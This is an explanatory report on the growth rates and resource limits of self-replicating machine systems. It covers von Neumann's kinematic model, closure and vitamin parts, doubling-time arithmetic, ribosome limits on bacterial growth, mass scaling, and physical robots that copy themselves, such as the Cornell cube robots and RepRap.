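# Growth Rates and Resource Limits of Self-Replicating Machine Systems

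## What a self-replicating machine system is and how its growth is measured

A self-replicating machine system is a set of machines that can together make more of every machine in the set. A robot that assembles other robots does not qualify if someone else has to supply the motors. Once the set is complete, the machines it makes can help make more, so its capacity can double repeatedly. This growth starts from the seed, the smallest working set of machines.

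The mathematician Edward Moore made the economic case for self-replicating machines in a 1956 magazine article, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Moore imagined an "artificial living plant" on the seashore that would use solar power to extract materials from air, sea water and sand, refine them into parts and assemble a duplicate of itself. An ordinary factory produces goods at a constant rate, whereas Moore's plants would produce more plants. If each made one copy a year, one plant would become more than a billion after 30 years, and Moore warned that they would soon fill the oceans and the continents if left unchecked. If machines can make all the machines needed to produce them, a small initial stock could therefore outgrow everything else. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill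 discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the entire world in this way.

### Von Neumann's kinematic model

Moore built on the work of John von Neumann, who wanted to know what logical organisation a machine needs to build another like itself. Two plausible arguments suggested that this was impossible. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, so each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. A machine that carried a full description of itself would also seem to need a description of that description, and so on without end.

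Von Neumann's answer, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture of 1948, now goes by the name of the kinematic model, because it deals with moving and joining parts. The machine floats in a reservoir that holds large numbers of each of about a dozen kinds of elementary part. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, pictures the reservoir as an endless lake. On its surface drift switches and delay units for computing, girders for structure, sensors, a muscle-like element that moves things, and elements that cut or weld. Copying then runs as follows:

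1. The machine holds an instruction that describes the machine to build. Physically this is a tape, a zigzag chain of girders in which a side girder at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint for 0.
2. A constructing unit, A, follows the instruction. It catches a passing part, tests what kind it is, throws it back if it is the wrong kind, and otherwise joins it to the growing structure.
3. When the structure is complete, a copying unit, B, makes a second tape identical to the first.
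4. A control unit, C, inserts the new tape into the new machine, separates it from the parent and turns it loose.

If the tape describes A, B and C themselves, the machine builds another A, B and C with the same tape inside, ready to start again. This avoids the endless regress because the tape does not have to describe itself. The machine uses it twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as a pattern to copy without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the early history of the field, compares the arrangement to a Lego kit whose instruction manual is also built from Lego. Von Neumann noted that the tape can also describe a further machine F. Every copy then makes an F as well as a copy of itself, so the scheme is also a model of a factory.

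However, it does not explain how to make the parts, which is the hard part of the problem. The lake supplies them already finished, and von Neumann saw that allowing parts that are too complex would remove the problem he was trying to solve. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA study, gives an extreme example in which a row of industrial robots is complete except that each lacks one fuse. A working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour. It has in some sense reproduced, but all the difficulty lies in making the nearly finished robots.

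A system's feedstock is whatever it takes in, from robots to raw rock. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest measuring the difficulty of a copying task by the length of the shortest program that can carry it out. They estimate about a million bits for a later version of von Neumann's machine, set out on a grid of cells, and up to a trillion bits for a factory that starts from lunar soil.

The kinematic model also ignores fuel, energy and repair. Freitas and Merkle point out that nobody ever built the machine or fully designed it, and Burks judged its parts too far removed from chemistry and mechanics to be of much interest in those fields. The model therefore shows that self-copying is logically possible, but it can't be used to estimate how long a machine would take to turn ore into a motor.

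### Closure

Engineers use the term closure for the share of its own materials, parts, energy or instructions that a system supplies for itself. A system with full materials closure can turn its feedstock into every metal, plastic and semiconductor in its own machines. Parts closure means that it can shape and assemble every component. Energy closure means that it generates enough power in the right form to do this work, and instructions closure means that it directs the work without outside control. In an example that Freitas and Merkle take from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, a blacksmith's tools can produce a duplicate set, but they lack closure of energy and instructions because the smith supplies the muscle and skill.

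Full closure does not mean isolation. Sunlight and rock still flow in; the system just collects and manages them itself.

A single part that a system cannot make for itself can limit its growth. Suppose a workshop of ten machines makes all its own parts except one controller chip per machine, and the number of machines doubles every month. With 630 chips in the storeroom, it can double six times, to 640 machines, and then growth stops. If a supplier then delivers 100 chips a month, the workshop can add only 100 machines a month, however many machines are available to build more. The next doubling takes more than six months and the one after that more than a year. Measured by weight, the workshop's closure might be above 99.9 per cent throughout.

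The chip in this example is a vitamin part, one that the system needs but cannot make. The term comes from studies of manufacturing in space, which estimated that a system could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure, with the rest delivered from Earth. According to Freitas and Merkle, if C is the closure, each unit of imported supply supports 1/(1 − C) units of output, or 10 units at 90 per cent closure and 25 at 96 per cent. This greatly reduces freight, but as long as C stays fixed, output can grow only as fast as imports do.

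Humanoid robot production faces a similar constraint. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* found that most robot components do not limit production. The main exception is high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement, which cap output at roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the current level. Epoch AI expects the cap to rise as suppliers respond, as normally happens with vitamin parts in an open economy, but a seed on its own has no suppliers.

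A system that lacks a part can add a machine to make it, but the machine is sometimes far too large for the job. Making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment, which is why chips top "everyone's list of 'vitamin parts'", as the engineer Friedman puts it in a remark quoted by Freitas and Merkle. The added machine also has parts, some of which may be new to the system. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the list of parts converges if each kind requires, on average, fewer than one further kind. A list of 1,000 kinds grows to 2,000 if each requires half a new kind, and to 10,000 if each requires 0.9. At one or more, the list never closes. Even with a closed list, the system must also make enough of each part, and make it fast enough.

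The factories of the United States show that closure is possible. Taken together, they can produce more factories, and Friedman points out that this is how the existing ones were made. But people work in those factories, and the example covers an entire industrial economy. When the NASA team wrote, no one knew how small a closed set of machines could be. Ford's River Rouge works near Detroit took in ore, coal and rubber and made nearly every part of a car on one site, but it did not build another factory like itself.

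### The growth formula

Suppose now that closure holds and that feedstock, energy and room are plentiful. Each unit of capacity then adds new capacity at a steady rate r, the growth rate, and the total N obeys dN/dt = rN. Starting from N0, the solution is N(t) = N0 × e^(rt). The doubling time T is the time in which total capacity doubles, so e^(rT) = 2, which gives

T = 0.693 / r

and lets one write the same growth as

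N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T).

A seed of 100 tonnes with r = 0.10 per month has a doubling time T of 0.693/0.10, or 6.93 months. Five years contain 60/6.93 = 8.66 doublings, so the seed grows by a factor of 2^8.66, or about 403, to some 40,300 tonnes of machinery. If r were 0.05, the doubling time would be 13.9 months and the total only about 2,000 tonnes, a twentieth as much. The size of the seed matters much less, because starting with 1,000 tonnes instead of 100 saves only 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the faster rate. Most of the argument about such systems is therefore about T.

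The formula describes growth while nothing runs short. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) reports a definition of self-reproduction that includes this condition. Under that definition, a system reproduces itself if it yields exponentially many copies of some object when the building blocks are "provided in excess". When something runs short, r falls. This happens, for instance, when only the machines at the edge of an occupied area still have room to build.

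The doubling time also depends on what is counted. *The industrial explosion* counts robots in existence and puts their latest doubling at six years, while Epoch AI counts robots produced per year and gives an average doubling time of about three years. Neither figure is the doubling time of a self-replicating system, since people and ordinary factories still do much of the building.

### Replication time and doubling time

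Replication time is the time one unit takes to make one complete copy of itself. It equals the doubling time only if every copy starts work as soon as it is finished and no machine wears out, though writers often treat the two as the same.

Growth is faster if parts of a copy can work before the whole is finished. If each half of a copy goes into service as soon as it exists, 1.5 machines are at work halfway through the first cycle. They build another 0.75 in the second half, for a total of 2.25 instead of 2. Dividing the cycle into thirds gives 2.37, and with ever finer divisions the total approaches e, or about 2.718. At that limit, the doubling time is 0.693 of the replication time. A lag slows growth. If a new machine needs installation, testing or a wait for power before it can build, the population grows like Fibonacci's rabbits, which must mature before they breed. Freitas and Merkle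 compared four such schedules over 20 replication cycles. The table gives their results for a single starting machine and the doubling time each schedule implies.

| When a new copy starts building | Doubling time, in replication times | Machines after 20 replication times |
|---|---|---|
| Piece by piece, during its own construction | 0.69 | about 500 million |
| On completion | 1 | about 1 million |
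| One replication time after completion | 1.44 | about 10,000 |
| Two replication times after completion | 1.81 | about 1,000 |

All four machines have the same replication time. Breakdowns can make replication time and doubling time differ even more. If each machine takes a week to make one copy and then fails, the replication time is a week, but there is no doubling time because the population never grows.

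### One machine or many

The arithmetic of self-replication applies to a group of machines that make one another as well as to a single machine that copies itself whole, like von Neumann's or the robot that popular accounts tend to picture. Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* treats a manufacturing system as a network and counts it as self-replicating if its units together make every kind of unit it contains. A lathe need not make lathes, provided that the lathe, the furnace and the assembly robot can make one together. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) describes a small theoretical system of 19 machines that each perform a single task. Seven sort blocks, eight recycle them, and the other four make sticks, copy, decode and build. The feedstock is finished blocks of eight types, so the design answers von Neumann's question of how to organise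 replication but does not cover how to make the parts.

Division of labour also affects replication time. In Hall's model, this is the number of basic operations needed to build the system divided by the number it can perform per second. Giving a machine a second general-purpose arm doubles its working speed, but if the arm also doubles the work of building the machine, the replication time does not change. Specialised units shorten it if they all have work to do, because each can be simpler and faster than a general-purpose arm. A factory can also start using a finished lathe while the rest of the new factory is still being built, as in the top row of the table. The growth of a factory or an economy is therefore better measured by the time its whole mix of machines takes to double than by the replication time of any single machine. The scarcest necessary machine can limit the growth of all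 the others.

### Kinds of evidence

Fast-growing organisms and past industrial booms provide observed doubling times. Engineering designs and input-output tables, the official tables of what each industry buys from every other, give calculated ones for systems that nobody has built. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* uses input-output tables to estimate how fast an economy could copy itself if labour were free. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reasons from money instead, arguing that a robot that pays for itself in under six months could finance a doubling of the robot population within months. Existing machines show how much closure has been reached so far. Energy payback, waste heat, ore and refining data, copying errors and the spread of populations over territory mainly set limits rather than estimate a speed. Limits are weaker evidence than they may look, because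 a system proven unable to double in less than a day could still take ten years.

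## Laboratory measurements of the fastest-growing organisms

Among systems that make all their own working parts, only living organisms have measured doubling times. According to *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens*, the fastest-growing harmless bacterium on record is *Vibrio natriegens*, first found in salt-marsh mud. *Pseudomonas natriegens, a marine bacterium* (Eagon, 1962) reports a generation time of 9.8 minutes for the species, under its older name. The bacteria grew at 37 °C in brain heart infusion broth, a rich extract of animal tissue, with 1.5 per cent sea salt. Because each cell divides in two, the generation time is also the doubling time. Later measurements in rich broth have reached 9.4 minutes, a growth rate of 4.43 per hour.

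These speeds do not last, and *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality* points out that the reports of doubling in under ten minutes come from short periods of growth. A cell of 10^-15 kg that kept doubling every 9.4 minutes would outweigh the Earth after about 21 hours, but in a flask the food or oxygen runs out long before that.

Doubling time depends heavily on food. A rich broth contains ready-made amino acids, the units that cells join into proteins. In a minimal medium of glucose and mineral salts, the cell has to make the amino acids itself. *Vibrio natriegens genome‐scale modeling reveals insights into halophilic adaptations and resource allocation* gives growth rates in minimal medium of 1.6 per hour for *V. natriegens*, a doubling time of 26 minutes, and 0.74 per hour, or 56 minutes, for *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium. Belliveau,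 Chure and colleagues note in *Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth* (2021) that even in the best conditions *E. coli* rarely grows faster than 2 per hour, or one doubling in 21 minutes. Both species therefore take about 2.7 times as long to double when they start from sugar and salts, which gives a rough idea of how much higher materials closure slows a cell's growth.

Glucose supplies both energy and carbon. Cyanobacteria and microalgae instead get their energy from light and their carbon from carbon dioxide, and the fastest of them double in a few hours. Duckweeds, which are tiny floating photosynthetic plants, can double their biomass in under 48 hours, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. These organisms come closest to Moore's artificial living plant. Animals need food made by other organisms. The same paper puts the doubling time of fruit flies at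 under a week, and *The industrial explosion* gives about six weeks for rats.

| Organism | Conditions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *V. natriegens* | Brain heart infusion broth with sea salt, 37 °C | 9.8 minutes |
| *V. natriegens* | Glucose and mineral salts | 26 minutes |
| *E. coli* | Best laboratory conditions | about 21 minutes |
| *E. coli* | Glucose and mineral salts | 56 minutes |
| Fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae | Light, carbon dioxide and mineral salts | a few hours |
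| Duckweed | Good conditions | under 48 hours |
| Fruit flies | Ideal conditions | under a week |
| Rats | Good conditions | about six weeks |

The last four rows are round figures for no particular strain, diet or temperature, so they deserve less weight than the bacterial measurements. Many other organisms are far slower. The tuberculosis bacterium takes 20 to 30 hours to double even in favourable laboratory conditions, according to *Evolution of Translational Machinery in Fast- and Slow-Growing Bacteria*, and some microbes in nature may double only once a year.

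### The ribosome limit

Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, and ribosomes make the proteins. A ribosome reads the instructions for a protein from a strand of RNA copied from part of the cell's DNA, and joins amino acids into a chain one at a time. Each ribosome contains about 50 proteins. Ribosomes therefore have to make the proteins for new ribosomes as well as all the cell's other proteins, and this sets a minimum doubling time for the cell.

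Belliveau and colleagues count about 7,500 amino acids in the proteins of one ribosome. At 15 amino acids per second, a ribosome takes 7,500/15 = 500 seconds to make the protein for another. At 17 per second, the top speed in their model, it takes 441 seconds. *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate* assumes 7,400 amino acids and 21 per second, which gives about 352 seconds. *Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems* gives 362 seconds.

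Adding ribosomes does not shorten this time, because each one is also one more to copy, as with the second arm in Hall's model.

These figures are replication times, and the doubling time can be somewhat shorter because different ribosomes can make the 50 proteins at the same time. The growth formula that Belliveau and colleagues use treats all ribosomal protein as working capacity:

r = v × f × φ / L

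Here v is the number of amino acids that a working ribosome joins per second, f is the fraction of ribosomes at work, φ is the share of the cell's protein that is in ribosomes, and L is the number of amino acids in a ribosome, 7,500. For an imaginary cell with no protein except working ribosomes, f and φ are both 1. At 17 amino acids per second, r is then 0.00227 per second and the doubling time is 0.693/r, or about 306 seconds (five minutes). The paper gives the limiting doubling time as about seven minutes, which is 1/r and omits the factor of 0.693.

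A real cell also needs proteins to take in food, release energy, build its wall and copy its DNA. If a quarter of its protein is in ribosomes, the formula gives a doubling time of about 20 minutes, close to the fastest growth of *E. coli*. To double in 9.4 minutes, *V. natriegens* would need about 54 per cent of its protein in ribosomes at 17 amino acids per second, or about 44 per cent at 21, assuming that its ribosomes are the same size as those of *E. coli*. Even a cell that made nothing but ribosomes would grow only about twice as fast as *V. natriegens*. The fastest bacteria have therefore evolved to grow quite close to the limit set by their protein-making machinery, though a machine that built itself differently would have a different limit.

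Measurements broadly fit this account. *Bridging energy and proteome allocation models allows prediction of the resource cost* reports that as a bacterium's food improves, the share of its protein in ribosomes rises linearly with its growth rate, except at slow growth. However, bacteria with similar shares can grow at very different rates. On glucose and salts, *V. natriegens* has 22.6 per cent of its protein in machinery for making proteins and *E. coli* has 21 per cent, yet *V. natriegens* grows more than twice as fast.

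Growth rate also depends on how fast ribosomes work and how many are active. An *E. coli* ribosome adds at most about 20 amino acids per second, and it slows when amino acids or energy run short, as *An optimal regulation of fluxes dictates microbial growth* describes. Almost all ribosomes are active in cells growing faster than about 0.75 per hour, but many are inactive in slower-growing cells.

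### Tests of other limits

Ribosomes might matter less if another process limited growth first. Belliveau and colleagues checked the main candidates against measurements of about 4,000 *E. coli* proteins at 36 growth rates. For each process, they estimated how much material the cell needs for one doubling and how fast one enzyme or transporter can supply it. From these estimates they calculated how many enzymes or transporters the cell should need, then compared the result with the measured number.

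A cell that doubles every 5,000 seconds (83 minutes) must take in about 10^10 carbon atoms as sugar in that time. One glucose transporter carries about 1,200 carbon atoms a second, or six million in 5,000 seconds, so the cell needs roughly 2,000 transporters. It has several times that many, and 2,000 cover only about 1 per cent of the inner membrane.

Energy supply has less spare capacity. The same cell uses about 5 × 10^9 molecules of ATP, which carries energy to most of its processes. An ATP synthase, the rotary enzyme that makes ATP, can make about 300 molecules a second. The cell therefore needs about 3,000 of these enzymes, roughly the number it has. It could make more, because a membrane packed with energy-producing machinery could supply about ten times the demand. Cells could not use all of that margin, because the membrane also has to hold other proteins.

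One slow step in making the membrane's fats runs at about one reaction per second per enzyme, so the cell needs about 4,000 of these enzymes. Having ten times as many would increase the cell's total number of proteins by only about 1 per cent. A shortage of enzymes does not obviously limit DNA copying either. A fast-growing cell needs about ten DNA-copying enzymes, but experimenters find nearly ten times as many, partly because the enzymes bind only loosely to DNA.

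In each of these cases the cell can compensate for a slow enzyme by making more copies of it, but it cannot do this with ribosomes, for the reason given above. Belliveau and colleagues nevertheless do not conclude that ribosomes alone limit growth at every growth rate. Most proteins in *E. coli* increase together as the cell grows faster, with little spare capacity, so a cell that increased only its ribosomes would soon run short of other components.

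At the highest growth rates, the supply of ribosomal RNA also limits growth. This RNA makes up about two-thirds of a ribosome's mass, and the protein calculation leaves it out. *E. coli* has seven sets of genes for it on each chromosome, and each set can supply enough for about one ribosome per second. Fast-growing cells make more by carrying extra copies of these genes, which they get by overlapping their rounds of DNA copying. Each round starts about 70 minutes before the cell division that separates the two copies. A cell that doubles every 25 minutes starts new rounds before the old ones have finished, so it carries about 2^(70/25), or seven, copies of the region where most of these genes lie.

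That makes 49 gene sets, which could supply about 73,000 ribosomes in 25 minutes. *Cell-Free Protein Synthesis From Fast-Growing Vibrio natriegens* reports 70,000 ribosomes in an *E. coli* cell growing at that speed, so by this rough estimate the genes are working at nearly full capacity. The same paper reports 115,000 for *V. natriegens* at a doubling time of about 15 minutes. *V. natriegens* also has more gene sets in its genome, at least 13 according to *Is faster always better?*, though the genome-scale modelling paper counts 11. In *Genome concentration limits cell growth and modulates proteome composition in Escherichia coli*, Mäkelä, Papagiannakis and colleagues (2024) argue that the amount of DNA relative to cell size also limits growth.

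Fast growth can also waste fuel. Efficient ways of extracting energy from food often need more protein, which leaves less for ribosomes. According to *Systems and Photosystems*, when nutrients are plentiful, cells grow fastest with less efficient pathways that need less protein, and they do better with the efficient ones when nutrients are scarce. The fastest-growing system therefore may not use its feedstock most efficiently, and much of the energy it wastes leaves as heat.

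### Replication time and mass

Bacteria are tiny, which raises the question of how much of their speed a larger system could keep. Freitas and Merkle plotted the replication times of 126 species and nine artificial systems, some real and some only proposed, against their masses. The masses span nearly 20 orders of magnitude. The line they fitted is

t = 1.78 × 10^7 × M^(1/4)

with the replication time t in seconds and the mass M in kilograms. A system 10,000 times as heavy takes ten times as long to copy itself. For a bacterium of 10^-15 kg the formula gives about 53 minutes, and for a factory of 100 tonnes about ten years.

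Freitas and Merkle concluded that three large artificial designs lie close to this line: a lunar factory from the 1980 NASA study, a space probe that Freitas proposed, and the auxon, a proposed machine of about 20 kg. They also concluded that large self-replicating machines built without nanotechnology may need months or years to copy themselves. The table compares the three designs' stated replication times with the formula.

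| System | Mass | Time from the formula | Measured or assumed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 10^-15 kg | 53 minutes | 21 minutes (*E. coli*), 9.4 minutes (*V. natriegens*) |
| Auxon | 20 kg | 14 months | 4.6 months |
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 10 years | 1 year |
| Replicating space probe | 443 tonnes | 15 years | 54 years |

The lunar factory is ten times faster than the line and the probe is nearly four times slower, so "close" describes these results only loosely. A factor of ten is easy to overlook on a chart that covers such a wide range of sizes, but in a forecast of industrial growth it is the difference between doubling every year and doubling every decade. The artificial points are also weak evidence for the trend, because nobody has built the factory, the probe or the auxon, and their replication times are the designers' own estimates.

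Small systems should copy themselves faster because materials and tools have less distance to travel and because small objects have more surface per unit of mass through which to take in material. Machines may not follow the same curve as organisms, however. Biologists explain the quarter-power law by the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that distribute energy and materials through a body. Engines and electric motors, which have no such networks, scale with the one-third power of mass. A small change in the exponent greatly changes the predicted replication time. With a one-third power, extrapolating from a bacterium that replicates in 53 minutes gives a 100-tonne factory a replication time of about 465 years.

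Design and feedstock can also affect replication time more than size does. One of the artificial systems on the chart, a simple Lego robot that its makers built, copies itself far faster than its mass would suggest. Freitas and Merkle note that replication time also depends on the number of parts, how much the system has to make from raw materials and how much of the control it can leave to outside equipment. They expect nanotechnology to replicate ten or a hundred times faster than organisms of the same size, while using more power for its size. But they estimate that their own design for a nanoscale assembler would be about a thousand times slower than the biological trend.

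### Organisms as benchmarks for machines

In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use animals to estimate how fast robots could double once technology has reached its limits. They look at the fastest-breeding animals with brains, which might be able to carry out complicated instructions. They think bacteria may be too simple, because a useful population of machines would have to be able to make all the other machines in a modern economy. Fruit fly populations can double in days, but flies are weak and have limited abilities, so they offer rats, which take about six weeks, as a more cautious comparison. They conclude that days or weeks would be a reasonable upper bound on the speed of robot doubling.

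*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar argument from flies, which have digestion, specialised tools and the ability to move and handle things. It adds that a highly automated economy would not face the predators, diseases and food shortages that slow animals in the wild. Unlike evolution, designers can also plan ahead, and could accept slower growth for a while to build infrastructure that makes later growth faster. The paper does not predict that industry will grow as fast as flies, and it acknowledges that industry faces constraints that flies do not, such as the need for planning permission.

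A reader who commented on *The industrial explosion* argued that flies should count as a lower bound on the speed machines could reach, and that biology gives no upper bound. The reader reasoned that evolution may not have found the shortest possible doubling time, just as the cheetah does not show how fast a vehicle can go.

The first half of this objection is right. An example shows that a growth rate is possible but doesn't rule out faster growth, and even the ribosome limit applies only to systems that depend on ribosomes. The second half is harder to accept. Flies show that machines with a fly's abilities can double in days. They don't give a lower bound on the achievable growth rate of machines that can also make everything in an industrial economy, because no fly can do that.

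Cyanobacteria use light to make all their own parts from carbon dioxide, water and mineral salts within hours, with no vitamin parts and no outside control. Complete closure is therefore compatible with very fast growth. Large size need not rule out fast growth either. A rat's body grows by the division of many small cells at once, and although a rat weighs roughly 10^14 times as much as a bacterium, its doubling time is only about 3,000 times that of fast-growing *E. coli*.

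But organisms work with a narrow range of materials and processes. A cell makes thousands of different proteins with one kind of machine, which joins the same 20 or so amino acids in different orders, and most of the chains then fold into shape in water at mild temperatures. Steelmaking needs furnaces at well over 1,000 °C, chipmaking needs very pure silicon and extremely precise equipment, and a power grid needs long metal conductors. No organism makes any of these things, so we cannot use biological doubling times to estimate how long a self-replicating factory would take to make them. The factory might manage without some of them, but someone would then have to show that the substitutes could do the same job.

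Another comment on *The industrial explosion* argued that a solar-powered factory cannot double faster than its panels can collect the energy needed to make more panels. A reply pointed to duckweed, which collects its own solar energy and doubles within two days. Duckweed is good evidence that physics does not require solar-powered growth to be slow. However, it uses the energy on the spot to make more leaf, whereas a factory's panels would also have to power furnaces and machine tools. Duckweed's doubling time therefore does not show how quickly anyone could make panels that do this.

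Another comment suggested using biology directly. Small creatures that breed as fast as flies could produce a large mass of living tissue, which would then reorganise itself into bigger animals, much as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. These "biorobots" could build ordinary mines and factories. If this worked, the supply of labour might double in days. The time needed to build furnaces and chip plants would still depend on their materials and equipment, unless living tissue could replace them too.

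## Machines that have been built to copy themselves

Since the 1950s, researchers have built several machines that make working copies of themselves. All of them start from material much closer to the finished product than glucose and salts are to a bacterium. In *RepRap*, a paper on a 3D printer that makes many of its own parts, Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) call a machine autotrophic if it copies itself from raw materials without help, and assisted if it needs people or other outside help for an essential step. They knew of no autotrophic machine outside biology, and the later demonstrations have been assisted too. The machines differ mainly in how much of the copy is supplied ready-made.

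### Robots made of finished modules

Of the machines in this section, a LEGO robot from Johns Hopkins University had the least work to do to copy itself. *An autonomous self-replicating robotic system* (Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian, 2003) presents it as the first fully autonomous robot to replicate itself. The robot is a small tracked vehicle made of four pieces: a controller, two treads and a gripper with sensors. Before each run, people lay out the pieces for a copy at known places on a two-by-three-metre surface, with painted lines between them.

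According to Freitas and Merkle, the robot follows a line to the right tread, grips it, carries it to the controller and pushes the two together. Magnets and shaped blocks correct small misalignments. The robot then fetches the left tread and the gripper in the same way. Twenty seconds later the copy switches itself on, drives to the starting point and repeats the routine. A cycle takes 135 seconds. In more than 20 trials, a few grasps went slightly wrong because a piece was out of place, but all the copies could make further copies.

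The robot therefore makes only three connections. The motors, electronics and program come ready-made inside the pieces, so the routine has no step like the one in which von Neumann's machine copies its tape. A later robot by Lee and Chirikjian (2007) assembled its copy from six simpler pieces, in surroundings that were only partly laid out in advance.

In *Self-reproducing machines* (2005), Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams describe robots from Cornell University made of identical cubes. Weiss reported in *Science News* that each fist-sized cube contains a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets. The cube's two halves swivel against each other along a diagonal cut, so a stack of cubes can bend like an arm, pick up another cube and set it down elsewhere. According to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, the researchers placed new cubes at feeding stations, and plates in the floor supplied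 power. A stack of four cubes built a copy of itself in two and a half minutes, with help from the unfinished copy. Hod Lipson, who led the work, saw practical difficulties in making robots with more cubes.

*Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that moves like an inchworm over a lattice of open, cage-like blocks. The robot consists of similar blocks with wiring, motorised joints and grippers. The paper shows it copying itself only in simulation, before any physical copy had been made. When the work appeared, the group's director, Neil Gershenfeld, told MIT News that a fully autonomous version was still years away.

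*Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, by Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, reports that the magnets between the robot's modules were too weak for it to build a real copy of itself. Their 2024 version uses solder joints and did build a second robot. A person feeds in the modules one at a time, the robot stacks them, and small heaters melt the solder. A central computer plans the movements, and the new robot needs a power connection after its first module is in place. When the stack grows beyond the first robot's reach, the new robot bends to help attach the last modules.

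Each joint takes about six minutes to melt and cool. The robot has eight modules, so its seven joints alone take about 42 minutes, nearly 20 times as long as a whole cycle of the LEGO robot. But the joints are strong, and the two robots then built a small beam that could carry one of them.

Adding robots does not always increase output proportionally. Abdel-Rahman and colleagues calculated how fast a swarm could build cubes of increasing size from blocks collected at fixed stations. At first, copying the robots raised the rate at which the swarm placed blocks. For larger cubes, the robots spent so long walking to and from the stations that output levelled off. It kept rising only when small robots also built bigger ones that could carry many blocks on each trip.

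The newest robots, from Columbia University, mostly grow rather than copy themselves. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots built from bars that lengthen and shorten and connect by magnets at their ends. Each bar costs more than $200 in materials. It contains two servo motors, a chip, resistors, magnets and batteries, according to the Financial Times' *Can we make robots that eat other robots?* (April 2026).

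A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. Three bars can form a triangle, and three more can form a star. The two shapes can join and fold into a tetrahedron, which can then pick up a seventh bar as a walking stick and move about two-thirds faster on a slope. An operator controlled these movements from a keyboard. Folding the first tetrahedron was difficult even on a specially shaped course, and no tetrahedron formed in 2,000 simulated runs with random movements.

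In one experiment, a robot made of seven bars came close to copying itself. It stood on a platform, reached down through a slot and lifted one corner of a flat pattern of six bars, so that the pattern could close into a tetrahedron. The process took about ten minutes and worked in three of ten attempts with the final set-up. The new robot had one bar fewer than the first, and the team did not have it lift another pattern.

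### Loose cells and simple parts

Frog cells are hard to rank as feedstock. Brown's *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication* describes 2021 work on xenobots, small clusters of frog cells that researchers assembled by hand to a computer's design. The clusters swim around a dish of loose cells and push hundreds of them into piles, and within days a pile can mature into a new swimming cluster. Solar Daily reported that one of these offspring then built a pile that matured into a second generation.

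Each loose cell already contains a genome, ribosomes and everything else it needs to live, although it looks like raw material because nobody has shaped it into a part. The parent only gathers the cells together. Nearly all the difficulty lies in making the cells, just as it lay in making the NASA study's robots that lacked only a fuse.

Lionel and Roger Penrose used much simpler parts in the 1950s. Their machine consisted of two kinds of wooden blocks with interlocking edges, on a surface that someone shook. A hooked pair of blocks caused loose blocks to hook together in the same arrangement. The shaking supplied the energy and moved the parts, so the blocks needed no motors or chips, and the time per copy depended on chance collisions. The machine was hardly more complicated than its feedstock and could only make more hooked pairs.

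Making a versatile machine from simple parts is harder. Jones and colleagues describe a positioning machine that Matt Moses built in 2002 from 16 types of snap-together part. It could in principle assemble a copy of itself, but its structure was not stiff enough, so it needed outside help to finish the copy.

### RepRap

RepRap makes parts as well as joining them. Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath started the project in 2004. The machine melts its main feedstock, a plastic filament three millimetres thick, and squeezes it through a nozzle to build up an object in layers. Jones and colleagues explain that the team chose this method with copying in mind. Laying down melted plastic takes very little force, whereas a milling machine needs a massive base to withstand the forces of cutting, and a copy would need one too. The team rejected methods that use lasers or inkjet heads because the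 machine probably could not make either.

The RepRap team built the first production RepRap in 2007, with plastic parts printed by a commercial machine. That RepRap printed a set of parts for a second one, which team member Vik Olliver assembled, according to The Engineer's *Machine copies itself*. In May 2008 the second machine printed one of its own parts, a belt tensioner, in about 20 minutes. After people adjusted it with screws and measuring callipers, the second machine worked as well as the first.

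In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (2009), Sells reported that RepRap printed 48 per cent of its own parts, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners made up 73 per cent of all the parts, so including them lowers the printed share to 13 per cent.

Figures for the second version of RepRap, Mendel, give rough estimates of the printed parts' share of its mass and cost. Mendel weighs 7 kg and has 1,110 millilitres of printed parts. These would weigh 1.4 kg if they were solid PLA, a plant-based plastic that RepRap can use, which weighs about 1.24 grams per millilitre. The machine usually leaves some air inside the parts, so their mass is nearer 1.1 kg. The materials for a whole machine cost €350. If the plastic cost €25 a kilogram, it made up no more than a tenth of that.

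| Measure | Share that RepRap printed |
|---|---|
| Number of parts, without fasteners | 48 per cent |
| Number of parts, with fasteners | 13 per cent |
| Mass (estimate for Mendel) | 16 to 20 per cent |
| Cost of materials (estimate for Mendel) | up to 10 per cent |

Mendel was half the weight of the first version and cost 30 per cent less, but the printed share of its parts, by number, stayed at 48 per cent. Some users raised it to 57 per cent by replacing the ball bearings with plain ones. Sells thought extra print heads for resin, conductive alloy and flexible plastic could raise it to 94 per cent. The remaining parts would include motors, cable, a heating element and some of the electronics. The RepRap project later gave a figure of 70 per cent on its website and said that future machines would make their own circuitry but not their chips.

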